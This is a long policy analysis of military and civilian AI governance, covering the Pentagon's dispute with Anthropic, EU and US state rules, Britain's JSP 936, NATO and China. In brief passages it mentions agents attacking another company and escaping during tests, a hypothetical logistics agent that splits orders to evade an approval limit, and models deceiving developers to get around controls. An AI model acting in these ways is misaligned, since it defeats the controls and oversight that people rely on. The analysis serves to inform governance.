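The government's argument starts from the premise that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* summarises the institute's brief supporting the government on this ground. Anthropic accepts the premise in general. Amodei wrote in February that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

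The next premise is that a supplier takes over part of those decisions if it forbids lawful uses. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If so, a commander might have to wait for a company's permission during an operation. But a supplier that refuses to sell its product for one purpose leaves the government free to buy a different product. The premise is strongest when only a few companies can supply a capable model and all of them impose the same limit.

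The third premise is that forces cannot depend on a tool that may stop working in combat, whatever the supplier's motive. The D.C. Circuit majority called the prospect of AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" in military operations "deeply sobering", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

These premises support the supplier clause better than they support the measures against Anthropic, because the clause applies to every company. They justify choosing another product or insisting on control of the off switch, but not ordering contractors to give up unrelated business with Anthropic. The government conceded in court that no statute authorised that order.

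Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also points out that the D.C. Circuit's reasoning could apply to a logistics company that refuses to send unprotected staff into a war zone. The government could respond that a frontier model is harder to inspect than a delivery contract, but that is true of every developer's model.

### The argument for the developer

Developers argue first that they understand how their models fail. In January Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's proposed limits came from its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". That knowledge is a good reason to listen when a developer says its model cannot reliably choose targets. But the Pentagon knows more about the battlefield and may have test results that the developer cannot see.

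The second premise is that the law lags behind what AI can do. Officials may be able to buy many separate records about Americans legally, and a model could combine them into detailed profiles of millions of people with little effort. OpenAI's added clause on purchased data suggests the concern is realistic. But whether such surveillance should be legal is a political question, and a developer's technical knowledge gives it no special authority to answer it. OpenAI says democratic institutions should settle such questions, and it supports legislation, but until Congress acts, a contract may be the only limit on this kind of surveillance.

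The third premise is that a faulty model may need urgent withdrawal. The events of June 2026 show both why speed matters and how hard it is to judge a flaw, though this time it was the government that wanted a model withdrawn. It cut off access to Fable 5 after learning of a possible way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic said the matter involved only a few known, minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find, according to Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026).

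The argument supports a duty on the military to take a developer's warnings about flaws seriously, and a right for the developer, when negotiating a contract, to refuse uses it considers unsafe. It does not establish that the developer should be able to disable the system. A developer can warn the military about a flaw without that power, and it may not know what soldiers would lose if it shut the system down.

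Punishing developers for setting limits could also make systems less safe. Seventeen former national security officials warned in a 20 October brief that companies could not keep their safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. OpenAI's contract shows that the Pentagon accepts some limits, but the warning remains plausible for limits that go beyond existing law.

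### A flaw in a model on a classified network

In a hypothetical case, a headquarters uses a model on a classified network to extract locations from field reports. The developer's researchers, testing their own copy, discover that the model gives the wrong location in 2% of reports that mix two map coordinate systems. The headquarters processes 200 such reports a day, so it gets about four wrong locations a day. Its staff have noticed a few errors but have not found the pattern.

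The developer knows about the flaw but not the damage it has caused. If its access is as limited as Anthropic's access to Claude Gov, it cannot read the prompts and may not know that anyone is using the model for map coordinates. The headquarters has the reports and can measure the damage once it knows what to look for. The description of the flaw may be unclassified, but details of its effect on operations could be secret, so the developer needs staff cleared to discuss them.

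The military can act first. Once warned, the headquarters could stop using the model for mixed reports, have people check those reports, or take the system offline. If several agencies use the model, the NSA Director could issue an emergency directive under NSPM-12. A commander whose troops are under attack might prefer a model that is right 98% of the time to no model, and is better placed than the developer to make that choice.

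The developer can work on a permanent repair, but this will take longer because Anthropic has to train a replacement Claude model rather than update the existing one. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers then test the replacement before anyone uses it. A supplier that runs its own filters, as OpenAI does, could perhaps block mixed reports within hours. But if it did so without warning, the headquarters might lose urgent reports and not know why.

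If the developer calls the headquarters at once and staff start checking the reports within a day, about four wrong locations will get through. If the developer waits 72 hours, the limit that S. 5601 would set for reporting acute national security risks, and staff then take another day to start checking, about 16 will get through. If nobody takes interim measures and the replacement takes 30 days, 120 will. A fast warning and a prepared fallback therefore prevent far more errors than a slightly faster repair.

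The case is harder if the developer believes the flaw could cause a massacre but the commander considers it tolerable. A developer without technical access can appeal to more senior officials or refuse to supply later versions, but it cannot recall the copy already in use. Under the state's argument, this limitation is an acceptable consequence of keeping command with accountable officials. It is easier to justify if someone outside the unit, such as an inspector general, must review the developer's warning promptly.

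### Replaceable models and agreed updates

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes that armed forces treat commercial models as replaceable parts of a system the state controls. Government software would route each task to a model, apply the rules on use, keep logs and require human approval before consequential actions. Operators could stay on a chosen version (version pinning), return to an earlier one (rollback) or continue with reduced functions if a model became unavailable.

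In the coordinates case, rolling back to an earlier version would help if that version lacked the flaw, but version pinning alone would keep the flaw in place. The headquarters could also switch to another company's model if it had already tested that model on the same work. Keeping a tested spare takes money and staff time. The second model will make different mistakes, so operators would need to practise with it before an emergency.

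Having several suppliers helps most when their failures are independent. If each of two models is unavailable on 1% of days, both will be unavailable on 0.01% of days, or about one day in 27 years. The benefit shrinks if they run in the same data centre, where one power cut could stop both. Iranian drones knocked out power to Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in 2026, as The Next Web reported. A second supplier also would not help with a usage limit if it imposed the same limit as the first.

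Wei and Shu offer a conceptual argument with no experiment, and they withhold the internal methods of the design they promote. Their proposed test is still useful to buyers, who would check whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. NSPM-11 similarly directs agencies to prepare to buy quickly from several suppliers.

Owning the hardware solves only part of the problem. Poland signed a five-year deal for Palantir's Maven battlefield software in November 2026, and its defence minister said the country would hold "all the keys". But as Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* observed, keeping the servers and data in Poland does not determine who updates the software or what happens if Poland wants to leave the contract early.

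Agreed update procedures would take fewer resources and would directly address the coordinates case. A contract could require the developer to report serious flaws within a day. It could also name officials who can receive the report at any hour, list temporary measures the military has approved in advance, and set a deadline for testing a replacement, with a shorter test for urgent repairs. Advance approval would satisfy the looser reading of NSPM-11's clause, because the government would know about the changes and have consented to them.

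Such a procedure would not have settled the dispute over Anthropic's two limits, because the dispute was about what the military may do with a model that works. Congress could settle that by legislating on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans, and the same rules would apply whichever company supplied the model.

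## How civilian AI safety rules compare

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier models, but the European Union has. The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on the companies that develop the most capable models, and the European Commission enforces them. The Act does not cover military, defence or national security uses. Some American states have passed narrower laws for developers, while US civilian agencies follow a White House memorandum on their own use of AI.

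### How the EU identifies the most capable models

The Act reserves its heaviest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes from a model's high-impact capabilities and can spread widely. The risk must also affect the EU market significantly, either because many people use the model or because the model could foreseeably harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

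According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model qualifies if technical tests show that it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model that it considers equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, so that classification does not rely on tests alone.

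A common way to estimate that number is to multiply the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the tokens (words or parts of words) in its training text, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the line, while one with 120 billion parameters trained on the same text needs about 1.08 × 10^25, just above it. The two would probably be about equally dangerous, so the line is a crude measure of risk. But a developer can calculate before training starts which side of the line a model will fall on, which it can't do with the secret cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409.

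The presumption can also cover models that pose no systemic risk or miss models that do. A developer may contest it by showing that its model's capabilities pose no such risk (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). If better methods make smaller models dangerous, the Commission can designate them individually or change the threshold.

### The four duties and the Code of Practice

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page lists four duties for developers of these models:

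- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

These duties deal most directly with dangerous capabilities, uninstructed actions and attacks on the model. They do little about dependence on a supplier. They cover a failure without an attacker only if it causes serious harm or reveals a systemic risk, so they would usually not cover a forecasting error that left a civilian depot short of fuel for a day.

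A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. Those who don't sign must show the European Commission that they have other adequate means of complying. According to the Commission, most of the relevant developers have signed. The Code requires signatories to examine four risks: cyberattack, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also sets deadlines for reporting incidents without "undue delay". A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

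The Code also requires developers to decide who manages risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities that a company can divide among several people: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Under the Pentagon's Risk Management Framework, one authorising official accepts each system's remaining risk, which makes it easier to tell who is accountable. The advantage of the Code's division is that one person can check another's decisions.

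### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

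The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked developers of systemic-risk models extra questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

On 6 November the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the year's incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had been reporting incidents but that her officials had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

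Whether the Act covers such incidents is also debatable. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page says that the rules do not cover research, development and prototyping before a model's release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a developer could argue that a similar incident involving an unreleased model fell outside the Act. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from a model's development, and Virkkunen treats the incidents as reportable. Her reading fits the purpose of the law better, because agents that escape onto the internet during a test can do as much harm as a released product.

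Others doubt that the AI Office can check what developers tell it. In a report, the think tank Pour Demain found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise these models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* In an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Pour Demain and other groups complained that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Commission has the legal power to inspect a model, so the complaint is about whether it has the people to do so.

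### What the security exclusion covers

Article 2(3) of the Act protects EU countries' authority over their own national security. It also excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as people sell or use them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) quotes this text in its marked-up version of the Act as amended in July 2026. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, not who owns it. The Act therefore doesn't cover a private contractor running a targeting system for an army, but it may cover an army payroll office that uses AI to choose job applicants.

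The word "exclusively" is hardest to apply where national security overlaps with ordinary policing. An interior ministry might buy one face-search program for both its intelligence service and its police. The Act would still cover the police's use, because the exclusion does not extend to law enforcement. If the intelligence service used the program to find a suspected bomber and then handed the case to the police, it would be less clear where the excluded use ended. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an analysis on the law site Verfassungsblog, argues that the difficulty of separating national security from public security creates legal uncertainty. While the law was still a draft, ECNL (2022), a civil society group, asked whether the military exclusion would extend to peacekeeping and conflict prevention.

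The exclusion also refers to AI systems, while the duties on the most capable developers concern models. A developer that offers a model on the open market therefore still has those duties for it, even if one of its customers is a defence body. It is less clear whether the duties apply to a model supplied only to defence ministries. The text does not exclude models by name, but the developer could still rely on the protection for governments' authority over national security.

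The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened an AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention places duties on governments and treats national defence and national security separately, whereas the AI Act excludes both together. National defence falls completely outside the convention. Governments also need not apply it to activities that protect national security, but those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions. An intelligence service that used AI to spy on opposition politicians would therefore have trouble relying on this exemption. In practice, the condition mainly repeats obligations that governments already have, and no outside inspector checks whether they meet it.

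### One model in a hospital and a defence ministry

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a general-purpose model with 5 × 10^25 operations and sells it throughout the EU. A software company uses the model to build a program that reads chest X-rays, which it sells to civilian hospitals. A defence ministry buys the same program for its field hospitals.

The developer has all four duties for the underlying model because the model is on the EU market and above the threshold. The civilian program is probably a high-risk system, since it is a medical device. The Act's requirements for such devices apply from 2 August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). They generally cover a program already on sale by then only if its design later changes significantly. Until these requirements apply, the hospitals rely mainly on existing medical device law.

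The ministry's use of the program is outside the Act as long as it is exclusively military. But if the ministry lends a field hospital to a town after a flood, doctors will be using the program on civilians' X-rays. *Recital 24*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains the exclusion and says that a system comes under the Act when someone uses it outside the military, even temporarily. The ministry might then need paperwork that nobody had prepared, even though the doctors would be using the same equipment. A sensible ministry would keep that paperwork for any system it might use in civilian emergencies.

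The two groups of hospitals could also help each other find faults. Suppose the program misses a collapsed lung in one of every 2,000 images from portable scanners. Civilian hospitals that take 40,000 such images a month would expect 20 misses a month. Field hospitals that take 400 would expect one every five months, and might never notice the pattern. Civilian reports could protect soldiers if the ministry's contract required the software company to pass on warnings.

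Information is less likely to pass from the military to civilians. Military surgeons might find that metal fragments confuse the program, a fault that could also harm civilian victims of an explosion. The Act does not require the ministry to tell anyone. If the ministry warned the developer after a soldier died, it would be unclear whether the developer had to report the incident. Its duty to report serious incidents concerns the model, which the Act covers, but the death involved a use that the Act excludes. The developer could avoid most of this difficulty by reporting the technical fault and leaving out where and when the soldier died.

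A Commission order could also affect the ministry indirectly. If the Commission made the developer withdraw the model from the market, the ministry's use would still be outside the Act. But the developer might stop maintaining a product it could no longer sell, so the ministry would need a tested replacement.

### State laws in America

California's frontier law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, so it would not cover the model in the X-ray case. Covered developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, certain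 crimes committed by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

The law excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", so a developer does not have to count a lawful American military operation as a catastrophic risk, even if the developer's model contributes to many deaths. The exclusion does not exempt the developer's other work on the same model.

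California requires developers to report a critical safety incident to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or an imminent danger to life to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. An incident without physical harm can also count if the model deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that openly broke into another company and hurt nobody might therefore not be reportable in California, although it could be a control incident under the October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA.

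California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking the law or the developer's own published framework. This gives developers a reason to promise little in their frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, a commitment that is hard to break.

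The low scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark, since the nuclear power industry has had decades to develop its methods. Some companies may also do more than they write down. But Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have promised more without inventing new practices.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely resembles California's law but gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also passed legislation on frontier developers.

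The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws through an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, but none of these is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on independent checks of frontier models, would have barred states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, released a summary of a version that would preserve stronger state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She may proceed without her Republican co-author, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If that version passed, developers would still have to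 track each state's rules, but Congress would have set a national minimum.

### What companies promised in the White House Accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. They promised four layers of control, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each company will:

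- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment in areas including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats
- give an internal team the job of checking those controls
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator check them too
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of the process

Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient to keep the client. Financial auditors face the same problem, but they work under professional standards, and regulators can punish them. The minimum standards that the signatories plan could narrow this difference if the standards are specific enough for an auditor to find a company in breach.

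A company faces no penalty for breaking its promise. The Federal Trade Commission might in principle treat a broken public promise as deceiving customers, but it would need to prove that the company misled them. The text says that it may eventually "make sense to codify" the steps in law.

### High-impact AI in civilian agencies

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025 to govern federal agencies' use of AI, except in national security systems. Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to services or safety. A program that recommends denying a disability benefit would qualify.

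Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. It must then monitor the system, train the staff who use it and maintain suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, people harmed by a decision must be able to get a human review and appeal. If the agency can't meet these requirements, it must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

Much of this resembles Biden's framework for national security systems. The largest practical difference is in appeals. A person who has lost a benefit usually knows it and can challenge the decision, but someone wrongly flagged by an intelligence service may never find out.

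### The Homeland Security waiver

The Department of Homeland Security handles immigration applications and disaster aid, but it also has intelligence offices and national security systems. Its Directive 139-08 covers AI in all of these areas. MeriTalk reported that the revised version lets the chief AI officer waive "any requirement", including the department's list of prohibited uses. The officer must consult relevant officials and document the technical and operational reasons. A waiver can't override law, regulation or government-wide policy.

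One prohibited use is relying solely on AI output to make an arrest, conduct a search or deny a government benefit. If the officer waived that rule for a face-recognition program, an agent still could not lawfully arrest someone without probable cause, and a court could examine whether the match was good enough. For a civilian system, M-25-21 would also still apply. Outside rules therefore limit the waiver most where the department makes decisions that people can see and challenge.

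The waiver leaves more discretion in national security systems, where M-25-21 does not apply and the governance policy that NSPM-11 ordered has no known public version. An AI system might label a traveller as a possible threat, which could lead to years of extra questioning without an arrest or a court case. Unlike Biden's framework, the Homeland Security directive allows waivers for prohibited uses. MeriTalk's account mentions no time limit on these waivers and no duty to publish them.

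There is a reasonable argument for some waiver power. A department can't foresee every emergency when it writes its prohibitions, and requiring officials to record their reasons for an exception is better than having them quietly ignore the rule. The directive would be easier to defend if each waiver expired after a fixed period and an inspector general received a copy. The directive doesn't cover the department's inspector general, but that doesn't prevent the office from reviewing how others use it.

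### The regimes side by side

| Regime | What triggers a duty | Harms covered | Who assesses | What is published | Who can stop a system | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society | Developer, often with outside testers; the Commission can check | Training-data summary; some safety summaries | European Commission | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
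| California's SB 53 | Training above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Developer | Safety framework and model reports | No official | Up to $1 million per violation |
| White House Accord | Company's signature | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; unintended access | Company and an auditor it hires | No stated requirement | The company | None |
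| M-25-21 | High-impact use by a civilian agency | Harm to rights, safety and services | The agency | Most AI uses | The agency | End of the non-compliant use |
| Pentagon cybersecurity rules | Operating a military information system | Loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability | Security staff and the authorising official | General rules | Authorising official; NSA Director in emergencies | No authorisation |
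| Pentagon weapons directive | Autonomous or semi-autonomous functions in a weapon | Unintended engagements | Military testers; senior officials for some weapons | General rules | Senior officials | No approval to field |

### Whether security rules are weaker

National security rules let outsiders see and do less than civilian rules, as critics say, but they are often stricter inside the institution. An official must authorise a military system before it can operate, even if it only tracks supplies. In the EU, a developer needs no such permission to release a model, however capable it is, and the European Commission can intervene only if it learns of a problem.

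Defence rules are also stricter about access and supply chains. The AI Act requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. The Pentagon gives teams a list of specific controls to choose from, keeps classified systems on separate networks and requires security clearances. It can also exclude a supplier as a security risk, though the dispute with Anthropic shows that officials can use this power against a company mainly because it disagrees with them.

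These advantages mostly help against attackers. An authorising official can reject a system that leaks secrets, but has less guidance on what to do about one that wrongly flags a thousand travellers. Those travellers also have few remedies, because security agencies seldom have to publish their tests, explain a decision or hear an appeal. Congress, inspectors general and the GAO do review the agencies, and the GAO's October report showed that such reviews can find gaps. But they examine programmes after the fact and rarely help individuals.

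The civilian rules are also weaker in these respects than they may look. Only the state attorney general can seek fines under SB 53, so a person injured by a model must rely on other law. The AI Office accepts complaints but doesn't pay compensation, and much of what developers give it stays confidential. Civilian law provides more outside scrutiny than security policy, but it still depends heavily on what companies choose to measure and report.

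The two sets of rules also cover different people. The AI Act mainly concerns whether a developer has made its model safe enough for the market, while an authorising official decides whether a particular office can safely use it. A model can pass one check and fail the other, so a government would still need its own authorisation even if it bought only from well-regulated developers. A law on developers would still benefit a careful army.

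### The case for exemptions, and against

Secrecy is the most familiar reason for exempting security agencies. A public report that a targeting model fails on vehicles covered with wet netting would show an enemy how to evade it. That justifies keeping the report from the public, but not necessarily from everyone outside the agency. The AI Act already requires regulators to protect confidential information. It also creates a section of its database that only regulators can see, for high-risk systems used in policing, migration and border control. A similar section could work for some intelligence systems, although each additional reader makes a leak more likely and allies may refuse to share secrets with a civilian regulator.

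Operational need is a better argument against giving an outside body the power to stop a system. If a regulator suspended a missile-warning model because of missing documents, soldiers could die before anyone resolved the matter. The argument is much weaker when applied to checks done months before deployment, or to a system that screens visa applications. A law could let a commander keep using a suspended system for a short period and require the commander to justify it afterwards.

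Governments also argue that national security is the state's own responsibility. The EU's treaties leave it to member countries, and Recital 24 of the AI Act adds that public international law is the better framework for military AI because it already governs the use of lethal force. That law limits which targets an army may attack, but it contains nothing as specific as the Act's duties to document tests and report incidents. It also offers little guidance on how an intelligence service should check a model that ranks the country's own citizens as threats.

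The legal basis for a complete exclusion is also weaker than governments suggest. The analysis on Verfassungsblog argues that the exclusion contradicts earlier European case law. In a 2020 case brought by Privacy International, for example, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law applied when a government ordered phone companies to give data to its intelligence agencies. The judges were interpreting a privacy law, and legislators may give a new law a narrower scope, so the precedent does not by itself bring military AI under the Act. But it suggests that judges may read "exclusively" narrowly when a private company supplies the system. An intelligence service that buys a model from a company with many civilian customers could find more of the arrangement subject to EU law than it expected.

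## Other militaries and international commitments on military AI

The EU's AI Act leaves military AI to national governments and international law. Britain has published unusually detailed rules for its forces. NATO's members share six short principles, and China has published its positions but little about how its forces check their systems. Since 2023, states have made several joint commitments on military AI, none of which is a binding treaty.

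### Britain's JSP 936

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, applies to defence projects that include AI. It covers target recognition, autonomous vehicles, logistics planning and language models for personnel work, but not search engines or office assistants whose output carries little risk. A British brigade using a logistics agent would have to follow it, whereas the Pentagon's weapons directive does not cover such an agent.

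In the UK Ministry of Defence, risk owners judge whether the evidence for a system is good enough and manage any vulnerabilities that its designers cannot remove. Each large defence organisation, such as the Army or the Royal Navy, also appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer. This officer sets up the organisation's procedures and submits an annual statement backed by evidence, but does not test or certify systems, according to the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025).

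Project teams rate the ethical risk of each use of AI by how likely harm is and how severe it would be. The rating determines who must approve the project.

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent under-secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A central body, such as the committee that approves investments |
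| Moderate or minor | The organisation responsible for the project, which can delegate the decision |

Teams rate the residual risk, the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended. This is common practice in engineering, but an AI agent can undermine it. Suppose a team considers a logistics agent a major risk if it can spend freely, but a moderate one if an officer must approve large orders. The moderate rating lets the Army approve the project itself. If the agent then splits its orders to stay under the limit, the Army is running a major risk that no central body has accepted. The ministry requires teams to manage risk throughout a system's life, so they should eventually correct the rating. They could avoid the problem by leaving out of the first rating any safeguard the agent might be able to evade.

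As evidence, the ministry requires teams to analyse how a system could fail or be attacked, and to define the conditions it is designed for. Teams must keep separate data for training the model, the developers' own tests, and verification by a different team. Tests must cover the limits of the intended conditions and show that the system behaves safely beyond them. After an update, teams must retest old behaviour as well as new.

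Like the Pentagon, the British ministry sets no general failure rate. It suggests that AI should perform at least as well as the people or older software it replaces. This standard works for route planning, where planners can compare the AI's mistakes with their own. It is less helpful for a task that nobody did before, such as summarising thousands of intercepted messages an hour.

Under JSP 936, staff must halt a system's development or use if serious harm is imminent or occurring, or if "catastrophic risks are present". The ministry doesn't define catastrophic risk, and the rule applies to its own projects. JSP 936 doesn't discuss frontier risk or give guidance on a commercial model that could help an outsider build a biological weapon.

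Applying these rules has proved difficult. In October 2025 the ministry said its implementation of responsible AI was at a "formative stage" and its organisations' biggest challenge was finding enough qualified people. A June 2026 review by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow identified eight areas of difficulty, including managing evidence, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* points out that the duty to monitor performance "at an appropriate rate" has not yet been turned into concrete contract terms. A supplier could therefore deliver a model that passes its tests and have no clear duty to help if the model's accuracy declines six months later.

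The ministry's Defence AI Centre published a handbook in 2026 that addresses some of these difficulties. As Whittaker explains in *AI and Defence*, it includes templates for model cards, which are short documents that record a model's purpose, performance and known limitations. It also covers system cards, which describe the larger system around a model, because a model that is safe in one system may be dangerous in another.

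### NATO's principles

In 2021 NATO and its members committed to six principles for military AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Reliability and governability deal most directly with vulnerabilities. Reliability requires an AI application to have a well-defined use and to be tested for safety and security in that use throughout its life. Governability means people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

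These principles are a political commitment. NATO has no inspectors to check whether its members' systems comply and no penalty if they do not. In October 2022 the alliance set up a review board, which NATO (2022) describes as a forum for putting the principles into practice. By late 2024 the board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI, according to the British ministry.

States may follow the principles more because they need to fight alongside allies than because they committed to them. Before British forces use AI developed abroad, the responsible officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy. If an ally has no test records for its system, British units could refuse to use it.

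The allies also describe the human role differently. The United States asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", while NATO refers to appropriate levels of "judgment and care", according to a comparison in The Cove, an Australian Army publication. Britain promises "meaningful human control". None of these phrases specifies whether a person must approve each attack, so a joint headquarters would need a more precise rule.

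When NATO revised its strategy in 2024, it recognised that AI was becoming a general-purpose technology but kept the same six principles, which it also applies to AI-enabled autonomous systems. Because the principles concern AI "applications", they affect a general-purpose model only through how armed forces use it.

### What China has published

In December 2021 China published a position paper on regulating military uses of AI, in which it called on states to keep weapons under human control, protect their data, and avoid using immature technology that could have serious consequences. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China added that countries, especially major powers, should be prudent and responsible in developing and using military AI. Neither policy statement sets out what tests a Chinese weapon has to pass.

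China's civilian guidance is more specific. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee issued in 2024 and revised in September 2025, discusses attacks on models, poisoned data, supply-chain weaknesses and loss of control. It also warns that AI could help people make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It covers much of what the civilian debate elsewhere calls frontier risk. But it is voluntary and mainly for civilian developers and users, and no public evidence shows whether the Chinese armed forces apply it.

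In 2022, China proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating the rest, but it defined "unacceptable" narrowly. A weapon would qualify only if it was lethal, acted without any human intervention throughout its mission, could not be stopped, killed indiscriminately, and could learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The prohibition would therefore not cover a drone that hunted people on its own but could be switched off.

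Outsiders can check very little of how China applies its positions. China has no known public equivalent of JSP 936, or of the GAO report that counted unfilled posts in the Pentagon's Responsible AI office. Chinese defence researchers write in journals about AI that is unreliable or easy to deceive, which suggests that they take the problem seriously, but their articles don't show what an officer has to do before putting a system into service. American and British forces also keep most test results secret, though their legislatures and auditors publish enough for outsiders to identify some of the failures.

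| Vulnerability | JSP 936 | NATO's principles | China's publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the system | Poisoned data, misleading inputs, data breaches | Security testing | Data security in the military paper; attacks on models in the civilian framework |
| Failure without an attacker | Use outside the intended conditions, declining performance, bias | Reliability and bias | Immature technology |
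| Uninstructed action | Behaviour outside acceptable limits, failures that spread between systems | Unintended behaviour | Human control in the military paper; loss of control in the civilian framework |
| Dangerous capability | Not covered | Not covered | Civilian framework only |
| Dependence on a supplier | Missing evidence, long-term support, foreign export controls | Not covered | Civilian framework only |
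| Frontier risk | Not discussed | Not discussed | Civilian framework only |

### The Political Declaration of 2023

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued a revised text that November. The declaration is not legally binding. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including the United States but not China or Russia.

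States that endorse the declaration agree to give each military AI capability an explicit, well-defined use, and to test its safety, security and effectiveness for that use throughout its life. They should be able to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Senior officials should oversee uses with serious consequences, including weapons.

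A state can endorse the declaration without showing anyone its tests, and no organization investigates complaints. The February version called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped that passage from the November text. The declaration may still influence militaries that had no AI policy, because it gives their officials a list of procedures to copy.

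### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which also include companies and researchers. The outcome documents are not legally binding.

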